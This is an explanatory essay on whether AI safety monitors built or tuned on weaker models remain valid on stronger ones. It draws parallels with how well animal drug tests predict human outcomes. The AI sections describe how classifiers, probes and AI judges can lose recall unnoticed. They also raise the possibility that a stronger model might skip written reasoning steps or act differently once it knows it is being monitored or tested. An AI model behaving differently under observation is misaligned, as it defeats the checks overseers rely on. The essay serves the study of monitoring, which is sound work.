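# Whether safety monitors calibrated on weaker AI models remain valid on stronger ones

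## What is a safety monitor, and what can change when the model behind it gets stronger?

A safety monitor is an automatic check that flags unsafe content or behaviour from an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most monitored models are large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They increasingly work as agents, running code and operating other software for users. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways round that training, known as jailbreaks. Models can also take harmful steps that no user asked for. Monitors are meant to catch both problems. Depending on the setup, an alarm may block an answer, stop an agent mid-task or bring in a human reviewer.

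Developers often build or test a monitor on one model, the *source model*, and then use it on a stronger one, the *target model*. The monitor's accuracy on the source model is evidence about its accuracy on the target model, but the strength of that evidence is uncertain. Medicine has relied on the same kind of inference for much longer, since researchers test drugs on animals before giving them to people. They have recorded how often animal results failed to predict human ones and debated what makes an animal a good enough substitute. That record can't establish how AI monitors behave, but it suggests ways to test the inference from source to target model and ways that inference might fail.

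### The main kinds of monitor

A text classifier scores how likely a text is to be unsafe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The researchers further trained a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, on synthetic examples, following a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier guards Claude Opus 4, a much stronger model. It scores the user's prompt, then scores the answer in batches as Opus 4 produces it. It always scores the answer together with the prompt, because attackers had learned to ask for answers that look harmless on their own, for instance with chemical reagents renamed as food flavourings.

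A probe takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text, rather than the text itself. The simplest probe computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations at some token, the weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a more elaborate probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters, very few compared with a language model, and keeps a running memory of the conversation. Its score should rise when a user asks for help with an attack, fall if Beam refuses, and rise again if Beam later starts to help.

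An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess another model's output or reasoning. A prompted judge is easy to make. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave a Gemini model a fixed detection prompt with the text to be assessed, and used its answer as the verdict. OpenAI uses a trained judge, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. This "safety reasoner" classifies a response using a list of biological, chemical and cyber threats, and blocks it if the category is high-risk. A separate OpenAI system checks an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it acts) and its actions for problems such as unauthorised data transfers or destructive changes that the user did not request.

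These kinds of monitor overlap. Anthropic's text classifier is itself a language model, and differs from an AI judge mainly in returning a score rather than an assessment. Companies also combine different kinds. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks whether a message touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and only the messages it flags go to the safety reasoner. For higher-risk uses, probes read the model's activations while it writes. If they detect signs that something harmful is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check confirms or rules it out.

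### Why developers build monitors on weaker models

Cost is the plainest reason to use a weaker model as the monitor. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second language model as capable as the first could double the bill. Even much cheaper checks add up. An earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to serve the model, which Cunningham and colleagues give as one reason its use was limited. They responded with a cascade, in which a small classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Because its alarms lead to a second check and not to a refusal, more false alarms are acceptable, and so a weaker model is good enough. OpenAI has moved somewhat in the other direction with Astra, accepting what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls a "significant compute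 cost" to monitor all of the model's tool use in its external deployment for misaligned behaviour.

The second constraint is access, which most affects people outside the companies. Training a probe requires the model's activations, and computing those requires its weights, which the leading developers keep private. Outside researchers therefore develop probes on models with public weights, which are usually weaker. Limited access also affects monitors that read a model's written reasoning, though less severely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's previous generation, it had that model's full chain of thought but not those of the older models used as baselines.

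A monitor also has to be ready on the day of release, when the public has not yet used the new model and no record of its misuse exists. Anthropic therefore launched Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately crude classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology and handed them to a less capable model. The company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier after launch. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but it also expected to keep calibrating them afterwards.

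These pressures create two gaps that are easy to confuse. The monitor may be a weaker model than the one it checks, as Haiku 3.5 is weaker than Opus 4. Or the examples used to train the monitor and set its alarm level may have come from weaker models. A developer can close either gap and leave the other open. For example, a very capable AI judge may still have an alarm level that suits last year's model.

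### What "transfer" can mean

The claim that a monitor transfers from one model to another can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

In the most literal sense, a monitor remains valid if it still works as a *frozen monitor*, meaning that the developer applies it to the target model without retraining anything or changing the alarm level. The developer can always do this with a text classifier or an AI judge, because both accept text from any model, but often can't with a probe. A simple probe has one weight for each activation, so it cannot run on a model with a different number of activations. Even when the numbers match, as between two versions of one model, the thousandth activation may not have the same function in both.

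A *refitted monitor* is a new monitor built with the same design, the same sort of training examples and the same rule for setting the alarm level as the old one. OpenAI treats its probes this way, training and tuning them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. The text classifiers in the same system are closer to frozen, since they are an updated version of those used for GPT-5.5 and earlier releases. Refitting relies on the recipe carrying over to the new model, rather than any one set of weights, and a developer can check this on the target model before release. Refitting does not remove all influence of the source, though. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on Beam's own activations, which they collected by running recorded conversations through Beam, but other models had originally written some of those conversations, so part of the behaviour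 was not Beam's.

In the weakest kind of reuse, a developer carries over only the belief that a method works. Kramár and colleagues offer their experience with Gemini as a case study for other developers. A company that reads it and decides to use probes on its own model has gained a reason to try them, but has reused no weights, no alarm level, and perhaps not even the design. Such a belief can also enter an evaluation unnoticed. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their new classifier with its predecessor, the new one was guarding Claude Opus 4 and the old one Claude Sonnet 3.7. They judged that this made little difference, because earlier work had shown that the strength of the whole system depends mainly on the classifier. They may well be right, but their comparison doesn't test this.

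### Thresholds, errors and a worked example

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen *threshold*. *Recall* is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the developer has to balance missed unsafe cases against false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, weighting false alarms most heavily. A prompted AI judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so making it stricter means changing its instructions or the model behind it.

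Both rates depend on the cases used to measure them. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their Haiku classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. Alfano and colleagues allowed their probe to flag up to 5% of harmless material, but that material was deliberately difficult, much of it legitimate security work that resembles an attack. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable. Recall is even harder to measure because real unsafe cases are rare. OpenAI measures it on a mixture of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had picked out, and synthetic examples. Other researchers deliberately train models, called *model organisms*, to misbehave so that there is misbehavior to detect.

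Another measure, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen unsafe case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers like it because it summarizes in one number how well a monitor separates the two groups. But relying on that number can mislead researchers about whether a monitor transfers to a stronger model, as a small calculation shows.

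Suppose that on the source model, scores are normally distributed (a bell curve) with mean 0 for harmless cases and mean 3 for unsafe ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of harmless cases exceed. This is the false positive rate. The threshold is 0.67 below the unsafe mean, so 75% of unsafe cases exceed it. The AUROC is the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is 0.98.

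Suppose the developer then applies the frozen monitor to a stronger model, where every score is 1 lower. The mean score for unsafe cases falls to 2, below the threshold, and recall drops to 37%. The AUROC stays at 0.98 because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the differences between safe and unsafe scores. Someone who tested the monitor on the stronger model but reported only the AUROC would wrongly conclude that it still worked as well as before.

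| Situation | Harmless mean | Unsafe mean | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0 | 3 | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Target model, both means lower by 1 | −1 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| The same, with a new threshold | −1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Target model, only the unsafe mean lower | 0 | 2 | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| The same, with a new threshold | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 9% | 75% | 0.92 |

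The downward shift is dangerous because it makes the monitor look better to the people running it. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are unsafe. On the source model, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms and 75 true ones. On the target model, it raises about 43 false alarms and 37 true ones. Complaints mostly stop, and the share of alarms that are genuine rises from 7% to nearly half, but the number of unsafe conversations the monitor misses rises from 25 to 63. An upward shift would be easier to detect, because raising both means by 1 would increase the false positive rate to 9% and users would notice within the day.

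A uniform shift is easy to correct and requires no unsafe examples. The developer scores a batch of harmless conversations with the target model and moves the threshold to the level that only 1% of them exceed. In the last two rows of the table, only the unsafe scores fall. Scores on harmless traffic stay the same, so the developer can't detect the problem without unsafe cases from the target model. No threshold restores the old performance, since recovering 75% recall now raises the false positive rate to 9%. Real scores are rarely this close to bell-shaped, and a real shift may combine the two patterns.

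### What may differ in a stronger model

A stronger model has different weights, and often more of them, so its activations will differ, and a probe's scores may drift or become meaningless.

The form of the outputs can change too. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that penalizing long reasoning during training might lead a model to skip important written steps, which would leave an AI judge with less reasoning to examine.

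If the model starts misbehaving more or less often, the share of alarms that are genuine changes, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. With the source-model figures above, if unsafe conversations become ten times rarer, that share falls from 7% to under 1%, and reviewers may stop taking alarms seriously.

A stronger model can also misbehave in new ways. OpenAI concluded that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. If all of a monitor's training examples came from models that could not do this, they include no such attacks.

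Finally, a stronger model may be more aware that it is being watched. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a model could become aware that someone is monitoring its reasoning. If it also has *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell that it is being tested, it may behave differently while developers are setting the threshold than it does once the monitor is in use.

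## How well have animal studies predicted what happens in people?

Researchers test new drugs on animals to learn whether the drugs work and whether they do harm. To learn whether a drug works, they commonly use an animal model, an animal with an induced or inherited condition that stands in for a human disease. For example, a rat with a blocked brain artery stands in for a stroke patient. Tests for harm are closer to an AI monitor because they end in either an alarm or a clean result. But the record on treatments is a useful place to start because it shows how much the apparent success rate depends on what researchers count.

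### How many treatments reach patients

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation...* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) drew on 122 reviews that had compared animal and human results, covering 54 diseases and 367 treatments, and traced what had become of each treatment. Because new treatments need time to reach the clinic, the main figures cover only the 281 first tested in animals more than ten years earlier. Half of these had entered a human study of some kind, 40% had entered a randomised controlled trial (one in which chance decides who gets the treatment), and 5% had gained regulatory approval.

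That 5% is an average across fields with very different approval rates. More than half of the 281 treatments were for circulatory diseases, including stroke, and only 1% of those were approved. Roughly 10% of the treatments in all other fields combined were approved, including three of the 15 for cancer.

The same paper reports an "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. Ineichen and colleagues took 62 treatments with at least five published animal studies each. For each treatment, they divided the share of clinical studies that were positive by the share of animal studies that were positive, then pooled these ratios into an average of 0.86. The figure is therefore not the percentage of treatments that worked in animals and went on to work in patients. It shows that positive results were somewhat rarer in people than in animals. Of the animal studies, 79% were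 positive, compared with 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials.

A ratio like this can be high even when animals are a poor guide to which treatments work. Suppose one treatment succeeds in 80% of its animal studies and 40% of its human ones, and another succeeds in 40% and 80%. Their ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average to 1 on the logarithmic scale statisticians use for ratios. That would count as perfect agreement, even though the animal studies ranked the two treatments in the wrong order.

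The 86% and the 5% are compatible because they measure different things. The 86% covers only well-studied treatments that had reached people. Many early clinical studies are small and have no control group, and Ineichen and colleagues counted a study as positive if it reported a benefit on any outcome, which is much less than approval requires. A treatment never tried on patients also lowers the approval rate, even though no human result contradicted the animal one. For 31% of the treatments that reached people, the first published animal study appeared after the first clinical trial, so it can't have guided the decision to start the trial.

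Other counts vary even more. In *Animal to human translation*, Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019) reviewed 121 publications that quantitatively compared animal and human results, and found success rates from 0% to 100%. The rates varied partly because researchers measured success differently. Some counted correct yes-or-no predictions, some measured correlations, and some checked whether a predicted quantity fell within a factor of two of the human value. Leenaars and colleagues also judged much of the evidence to be old and at high risk of bias, and concluded that it was too unreliable to settle how well animal studies predict human results.

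Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, show that the success rate within one data set can depend heavily on how success is defined. They reviewed 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, of treatments for acute injuries such as burns and spinal cord damage in rodents and rabbits. A fifth of the studies led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs with enough human data to classify, regulators had approved three (3.6%) as new drugs for the injury studied in animals. Including four approvals with caveats, such as a drug that followed others of its class, raises the rate to 8.4%, and counting approvals in any country and for any disease raises it to 49%. All 83 drugs had already reached human trials, so the 3.6% isn't directly comparable with Ineichen and colleagues' 5%, which also covers treatments never tested in people.

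### The stroke drug NXY-059

Stroke research has one of the worst records of animal results carrying over to people, and the drug NXY-059 is a well-documented example. In an ischaemic stroke, a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. NXY-059 traps free radicals, reactive molecules that contribute to the damage. The animal evidence for it was unusually good for the field. In 1999, a group of academic and industry researchers, the Stroke Therapy Academic Industry Roundtable (STAIR), had drawn up criteria for such evidence, including replication in a second laboratory, tests in both sexes and in primates, and measures of behaviour as well as brain tissue. Together, the NXY-059 studies met all of these criteria.

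The first large trial, SAINT I, seemed to support the animal results. Lees, Zivin and colleagues (2006) reported less disability among treated patients, though no significant improvement in neurological function. AstraZeneca, the company behind the drug, then sponsored a larger trial, SAINT II, which enrolled 3,306 patients, according to *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007). It found no benefit. In *NXY-059 for the Treatment of Acute Stroke*, Diener, Lees and colleagues (2008) pooled the 5,028 patients from both trials. The odds ratio for a better outcome was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.13), where 1 means no effect. Deaths were almost equal, at 16.7% with the drug and 16.5% with placebo. The researchers concluded that the good result in SAINT I was probably due to chance.

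After the failure, other researchers went back to the animal studies. *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* combines the results of nine publications covering 408 animals. On average the drug reduced the volume of dead brain tissue by 43%, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how the researchers had worked:

| Feature of the experiment | Reduction where reported | Reduction elsewhere |
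|---|---|---|
| Animals assigned to drug or control at random | 20% | 53% |
| Assignment concealed from the experimenters | 25% | 54% |
| Rats with high blood pressure instead of healthy animals | 18% | 48% |

Only three of the nine publications reported random assignment. The evidence as a whole had met the STAIR criteria, but most of the individual studies lacked basic protection against bias. The reviewers argue that this confounds the case for the drug. Even so, the better experiments still showed a benefit of about 20%, so bias can explain why the effect looked so large but perhaps not why it disappeared in patients. Bath, Gray and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke*, using data on 585 animals, including four unpublished studies. The drug still protected the animals, although there were signs that negative results had gone unpublished.

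The conditions of the animal experiments also differed from those of the trials. About 77% of SAINT II patients had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals. Half of the animals received the drug within 145 minutes, whereas patients in SAINT II waited 228 minutes on average. In one series of rabbit experiments, the benefit disappeared when treatment began three hours after the blockage. Delay alone can't explain the different results, because marmosets improved when treated after four hours, and the pooled trials showed no greater benefit in patients treated within four hours than in those treated later. But only 105 of the 4,946 treated patients began treatment within two hours, too few to rule out a benefit from very early treatment.

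Diener and colleagues found that 96% of the patients they measured had blood levels of the drug well above those that had protected animals. This rules out one explanation for why the drug didn't work in patients, which is that they received too little of it.

### Why promising treatments fail

Tirilazad, another stroke drug, also did better in animals than in people. It shrank the damaged area by 29% on average in studies of 544 animals, according to *Quest for Quality in Translational Stroke Research*, but worsened outcomes in patients. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the efficacy of tirilazad in experimental stroke* gives three possible explanations for such a contradiction: the animal studies were falsely positive, the human trials were falsely negative, or the two tested the drug under different conditions.

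Plenty of evidence shows that weak design produces false positives. In the acute-injury studies that Entwistle and colleagues reviewed, only 18% described an adequate method of random assignment and only 8% an adequate way of concealing it. Selective publication makes this worse. The four treatments that had moved most often from animal studies into trials (minocycline, cooling the body, erythropoietin and progesterone) all failed or gave inconclusive results in the trials meant to settle whether they worked. Entwistle and colleagues suggest that a long list of positive papers may reflect laboratories' choices about what to publish more than the drug's effects. Ineichen and colleagues describe an analysis of 37 stroke treatments in which the benefit shrank from animal studies to early trials, and again from early trials to large ones. One would expect this pattern if poor design had inflated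 the early results, but it could also have other causes.

Conditions in animal studies can differ from those in patients even when researchers are careful. Ineichen and colleagues note that in research on cardiac arrest, animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, while patients received them after about 19.4 minutes. Researchers have also tested many stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses.

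Differences between species are harder to discover in advance. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in both animals and people. It also had a severe side effect in patients, caused by a virus that rodents do not carry, so even perfectly randomised experiments in rats would not have revealed it.

Human trials can mislead too. SAINT I showed a benefit that wasn't there. Trials can also miss real benefits, and Ineichen and colleagues note that many early neurology trials are too small to detect an effect, while some use outcomes that matter little to patients. They lean towards poor design, in both animal studies and early trials, as the main reason so few treatments gain approval. They also ask how often development fails in fields that largely do without animals, such as medical devices. Few people have tried to answer this. If the failure rate there is similar, the use of animals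 explains less of the failure in drug development.

Leenaars and colleagues write that some scientists think animals are too different from people to predict human results at all, while others think better experiments would solve most of the problem. The NXY-059 data give some support to the second view, because careful experiments produced estimates closer to the human result. But those estimates were still wrong for the patients in the trials.

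These causes require different checks for an AI monitor. If a careless test led a developer to overestimate the monitor's accuracy, carefully repeating the test on the source model will expose the error. But if the target model differs in a way that matters, the monitor can fail on it even when every repeat on the source model succeeds.

### How to score a safety test

Toxicologists score animal safety tests with the same arithmetic used to score monitors. *Sensitivity*, their word for recall, is the share of drugs harmful to people that the test flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless drugs that the test clears, or one minus the false positive rate. Both measure how often the test is right given a drug's true effect in people. A company that has only the test result needs to know how likely that result is to be right, which predictive values measure. The *positive predictive value*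 is the share of flagged drugs that prove toxic in people, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared drugs that prove harmless.

A test's negative predictive value, the share of the drugs it clears that are harmless, falls when more of the drugs tested are toxic. If 200 of 1,000 drugs are toxic, a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% misses 60 of them and clears 640 of the 800 harmless ones, so its negative predictive value is 91%. If 500 are toxic, the same test misses 150 and clears 400 of the 500 harmless ones, so its negative predictive value is 73%.

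| | 20% of drugs toxic | 50% of drugs toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Share harmless before testing | 80% | 50% |
| Negative predictive value | 91% | 73% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 78% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Inverse negative likelihood ratio | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Likelihood ratios measure how informative a test result is, separately from how common toxicity is. The positive ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, so an alarm is 3.5 times as likely with a toxic drug as with a harmless one. The inverse negative ratio is the specificity divided by the share of toxic drugs that the test misses, here 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.7, so a clean result is 2.7 times as likely with a harmless drug as with a toxic one. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. When 20% of drugs are toxic, the odds that a drug is harmless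 are 4 to 1, and a clean result raises them to about 10.7 to 1, which is the 91% in the table. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and toxicologists generally regard a ratio above 10 as strong evidence.

This matters even more for AI monitors. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations are unsafe, as in the earlier example, a monitor that never raises an alarm would have a negative predictive value of 99.9%.

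Likelihood ratios don't depend on how common toxic drugs are, but they do depend on what those drugs are like. If a new generation of drugs harms people in ways that animals seldom show, sensitivity drops and both ratios become less informative.

### What animal safety tests catch

In 2000, Olson and colleagues published an early survey of 150 drugs. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities in phase 1* (Atkins, George and colleagues, 2020) reports that rodents and non-rodents together showed the same toxicity as people for 71% of the drugs. The figure was 63% for non-rodents alone and 43% for rodents alone. These percentages measure sensitivity and don't account for false alarms, so a test that flagged every drug would score 100%.

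In 2017 Monticello and colleagues, working with an industry consortium, published results for 182 drugs that included false alarms. The positive predictive value was 43% and the negative predictive value was 86%. *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests* (Bailey and Balls, 2019) points out that the average likelihood ratios were much less impressive, at 2.9 for an alarm and 1.5 to 1.6 for a clean result. If we treat these averages as describing a single test, all four numbers fit a toxicity rate of about 20% and a sensitivity of a little under half. A clean animal test would then raise the chance of no toxicity in people from about 80% to 86%.

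Atkins and colleagues compared animal results for 108 cancer drugs with those of phase 1 trials, the first and usually smallest trials in people. They sorted toxic effects into 13 broad categories and found a median positive predictive value of 65% and a median negative predictive value of 50%. The negative predictive value was far lower than in Monticello's data, but this doesn't show that the animal tests were worse, because cancer drugs are much more toxic. In people, 97% of these drugs caused a gastrointestinal reaction, so a clean animal result in that category was nearly always wrong, however good the test was.

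The same study shows the effect of the toxicity rate directly. Atkins and colleagues used the same animal results but counted only severe human reactions, which are less common. The median negative predictive values for the four species rose from 50–57% to 71–81%, and the median positive predictive values fell from 57–72% to 38–60%.

The largest comparison is *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, by Liu and Fan (2026), two scientists at the drug company Johnson & Johnson. They used two commercial databases covering 7,565 drugs and relied mainly on likelihood ratios. Toxic effects in animals were informative for some specific, easily recognised effects in people. The positive likelihood ratio was 16 for neutropenia (a shortage of certain white blood cells) with small-molecule drugs, and over 300 for immune-mediated hepatitis across all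 drugs. It was only 2.2 for the broad label "hepatotoxicity", and low for fatigue, which an animal can't report.

Clean results in animals were much weaker evidence. For broad groups of effects, most of the inverse negative ratios were close to 1, which means that a clean result was almost no evidence of safety in people. For specific effects, most were below 3. A test can have a high positive ratio and still tell us almost nothing when it finds no problem. For example, a test that catches only 10% of toxic drugs and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones has a positive ratio of 20 and an inverse negative ratio of 1.1.

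The databases do not record every effect that researchers looked for and failed to find, so Liu and Fan had to treat unreported effects as absent. Some of the highest ratios are also based on few cases. Still, 97% of the effects that were significant in an earlier analysis of 2,259 drugs were also significant in theirs.

### The dispute over what these figures show

Monticello and colleagues concluded that their results support the current system of requiring drugs to pass animal tests before people receive them, because most of the drugs that looked safe in animals also proved safe in first human trials. Liu and Fan likewise describe the 86% figure as evidence that the absence of toxicity in animals strongly predicts its absence in people.

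Bailey and Balls reject this reading. Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, and Balls is at the University of Nottingham. They argue that the 86% mostly reflects how few of the drugs were toxic, which Monticello and colleagues concede. Drugs reach that stage only after computer models and cell tests have screened out many of the dangerous ones, so that earlier screening accounts for some of the 86%. In Bailey and co-authors' own data, if a drug has a 70% chance of being harmless before the animal test, a clean result raises that to 74% on average. The figure is 72% for dogs and 70.4% for monkeys.

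The data from the two sides largely agree on clean results. Clark and Steger-Hartmann, industry scientists who analysed more than 3,000 drugs, also found that the absence of an effect in animals was not a good predictor of safety. Liu and Fan's own likelihood ratios, which are close to 1, are hard to reconcile with their description of the 86%. The remaining dispute is over which measure to use. The negative predictive value measures how safe a drug is once it has come this far, while the likelihood ratio measures how much the animal test added. Anyone deciding whether a test is worth relying on needs the likelihood ratio.

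They disagree more about whether toxic effects in animals predict toxic effects in people. Clark and Steger-Hartmann regard many animal findings as predictive. Bailey and Balls accept that toxic effects in animals often recur in people, but they saw no clear pattern in which ones do, so they considered such findings too unreliable to use. Liu and Fan's larger data set weakens that objection because it shows something of a pattern, with well-defined effects carrying over better than vague ones.

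The industry side's best argument is that these studies leave out most drugs that badly harmed animals, because developers usually abandon them before testing them in people. Atkins and colleagues note that doctors may also prevent a toxic effect because animal tests warned them of it, which makes a successful warning look like a false alarm in the data. Both effects make animal tests look worse than they are. But Bailey and Balls point out that developers also abandon drugs that would have been harmless in people, and the studies miss those errors too. They add that first human trials have a good safety record partly because they involve few volunteers and small doses. Nobody can directly measure how many of the abandoned drugs would have harmed people, since that would mean giving people drugs that had poisoned animals. AI developers are better placed, because they can read the conversations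 that a monitor blocked and can put dangerous requests to the target model in a closed test.

Shanks, Greek and Greek (2009), in *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, argue that a medical test needs predictive values of at least 95% to be useful, but this stricter standard would not settle the argument. Only 4% of the cancer drugs studied by Atkins and colleagues caused hormonal toxicity in people, so even a coin toss would have a negative predictive value of 96% for that effect.

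### The TGN1412 trial

A drug can look safe in animals and still harm people, as the first human trial of an antibody called TGN1412 showed in 2006. The antibody acts on T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one through its receptor for foreign material and one through a second receptor, CD28. As *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains, TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 without the usual signal from foreign material. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. In rodents, antibodies of this kind mainly boosted regulatory T cells, which hold other T cells back, so the drug could plausibly help patients whose immune system was attacking their own body.

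TeGenero also had a good reason to trust its monkey tests. According to *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster*, the researchers chose cynomolgus and rhesus monkeys because the outer part of their CD28 is identical to the human one, and the antibody binds to both about equally strongly. They gave monkeys repeated doses of 5 to 50 milligrams per kilogram. Neither the monkeys nor the mice showed any sign of the danger.

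On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men received the antibody at about the same time. All six developed a life-threatening cytokine storm, a surge of the signalling proteins that drive inflammation, and were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. At least four had multiple organ failure. All six survived, some with permanent injuries. An expert group under Sir Gordon Duff later recommended changes to first-in-human trials.

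The British medicines regulator found that the drug was pure and correctly made, which ruled out contamination. Researchers next suspected a small difference between human and monkey CD28, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*, but further work confirmed that the relevant parts were identical. Researchers did not identify a likely mechanism until 2010. In people, TGN1412 also activates effector memory T cells, which remain in the tissues after an infection and release inflammatory proteins when reactivated. The corresponding cells in these monkeys do not carry CD28, so the antibody could not activate them. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* describes this difference as unknown at the time of the trial. The explanation may be incomplete, since *Living in LALA land*, a later review of antibody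 design, suggests that researchers underrated the role of Fc receptors, which bind the antibody's stem.

Mice had been protected for a different reason, their regulatory T cells. Gogishvili, Langenhorst and colleagues gave mice an equivalent antibody and found only harmless levels of the inflammatory proteins in the blood (*Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice*, 2009). When they removed the regulatory T cells first, the proteins spread through the body. The safe results in mice and monkeys therefore seemed to confirm each other, although each species was protected by something that did not protect the volunteers.

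Bailey and Balls note that researchers later showed tests without animals could have detected the danger. One trial can't establish how often animal tests miss a hazard of this kind, and such disasters are rare in first human trials. But TeGenero had chosen its monkeys with care. It had checked that the antibody's target was the same in monkeys and people, and it was, but the two species differed in which cells carried it.

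## What makes an animal model valid?

TeGenero relied on its monkey tests because one protein matched the human version. Whether such a likeness is enough is a question of *external validity*, which is whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it. Random assignment and similar precautions secure only *internal validity*. They can show that a drug caused the improvement in the rats tested, but not that it will help other animals or people. Researchers who study mental illness have debated external validity in unusual detail because rats can't report guilt or despair, so researchers have to justify using rats' behaviour as a stand-in for depression.

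### From McKinney and Bunney to Willner

In *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, Belzung and Lemoine (2011) report that the earliest list of criteria they could find was Janssen's, from 1964. Janssen wanted to screen new compounds quickly, so the list's eight criteria included speed, simplicity and reproducibility, but none required any resemblance to a patient.

Five years later McKinney and Bunney asked whether animals could model depression at all. Some of their evidence came from the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues, who had separated infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers. The infants first screeched and scampered about, then became inactive. The psychoanalyst John Bowlby had described the same two phases in young children separated from their mothers in hospital. The children also went through a third phase, detachment, which the monkeys did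 not. As van den Berg (2022) explains in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, McKinney and Bunney could make this comparison because they defined depression by visible changes such as social withdrawal and weight loss, rather than by a despairing mood.

McKinney and Bunney set five requirements for an animal model. The animal's symptoms should be analogous to the patient's, the changes in its behaviour should be observable and measurable, independent observers should agree on them, treatments that work in people should work in the animal, and other researchers should be able to reproduce the model. Later papers often credit them with a different list of four: the same cause, symptoms, biochemistry and response to treatment. Belzung and Lemoine found only symptoms and treatment in the original paper. Similarity of cause came from Abramson and Seligman in 1977, who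 also asked whether an animal model represents a whole disorder or only a subgroup of cases, a question that later writers mostly dropped.

Most researchers now use three criteria that Willner proposed in 1984. *Face validity* means that the animal visibly resembles the patient, chiefly in its symptoms. *Construct validity*, an idea Willner took from psychological testing, means that a sound theory connects what happens in the animal to the human disorder, including its causes. *Predictive validity*, as Willner defined it, means that drugs have the same effects in the animal as in patients. Other researchers use the term more broadly, for how closely any result in the stand-in matches the result in the system of interest. This broader sense is the one that matters for monitors.

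### Learned helplessness scored on all three

In Seligman's experiments on learned helplessness, some dogs received electric shocks they could not escape, while others received shocks they could escape. Later all the dogs could escape, but the first group passively accepted the shocks. Seligman thought they had learned that nothing they did would help. The matching theory of depression holds that people become depressed because they believe they are helpless.

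Learned helplessness does well on predictive validity. According to van den Berg, Willner found that several types of antidepressant reversed the helplessness and that drugs known not to work against depression did not, although nobody had tried all of the ineffective drugs. The first check corresponds to a monitor's recall and the second to its false positive rate, with drugs in place of conversations. Willner also wanted drugs that are more potent in patients to be more potent in the animal, but the drugs tested were too similar in potency to test this.

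The face validity of the learned helplessness model is mixed. Helpless animals have many symptoms that resemble those of depressed patients, but helplessness also accompanies other psychiatric disorders, and it isn't clear that any particular group of depressed patients has this set of symptoms.

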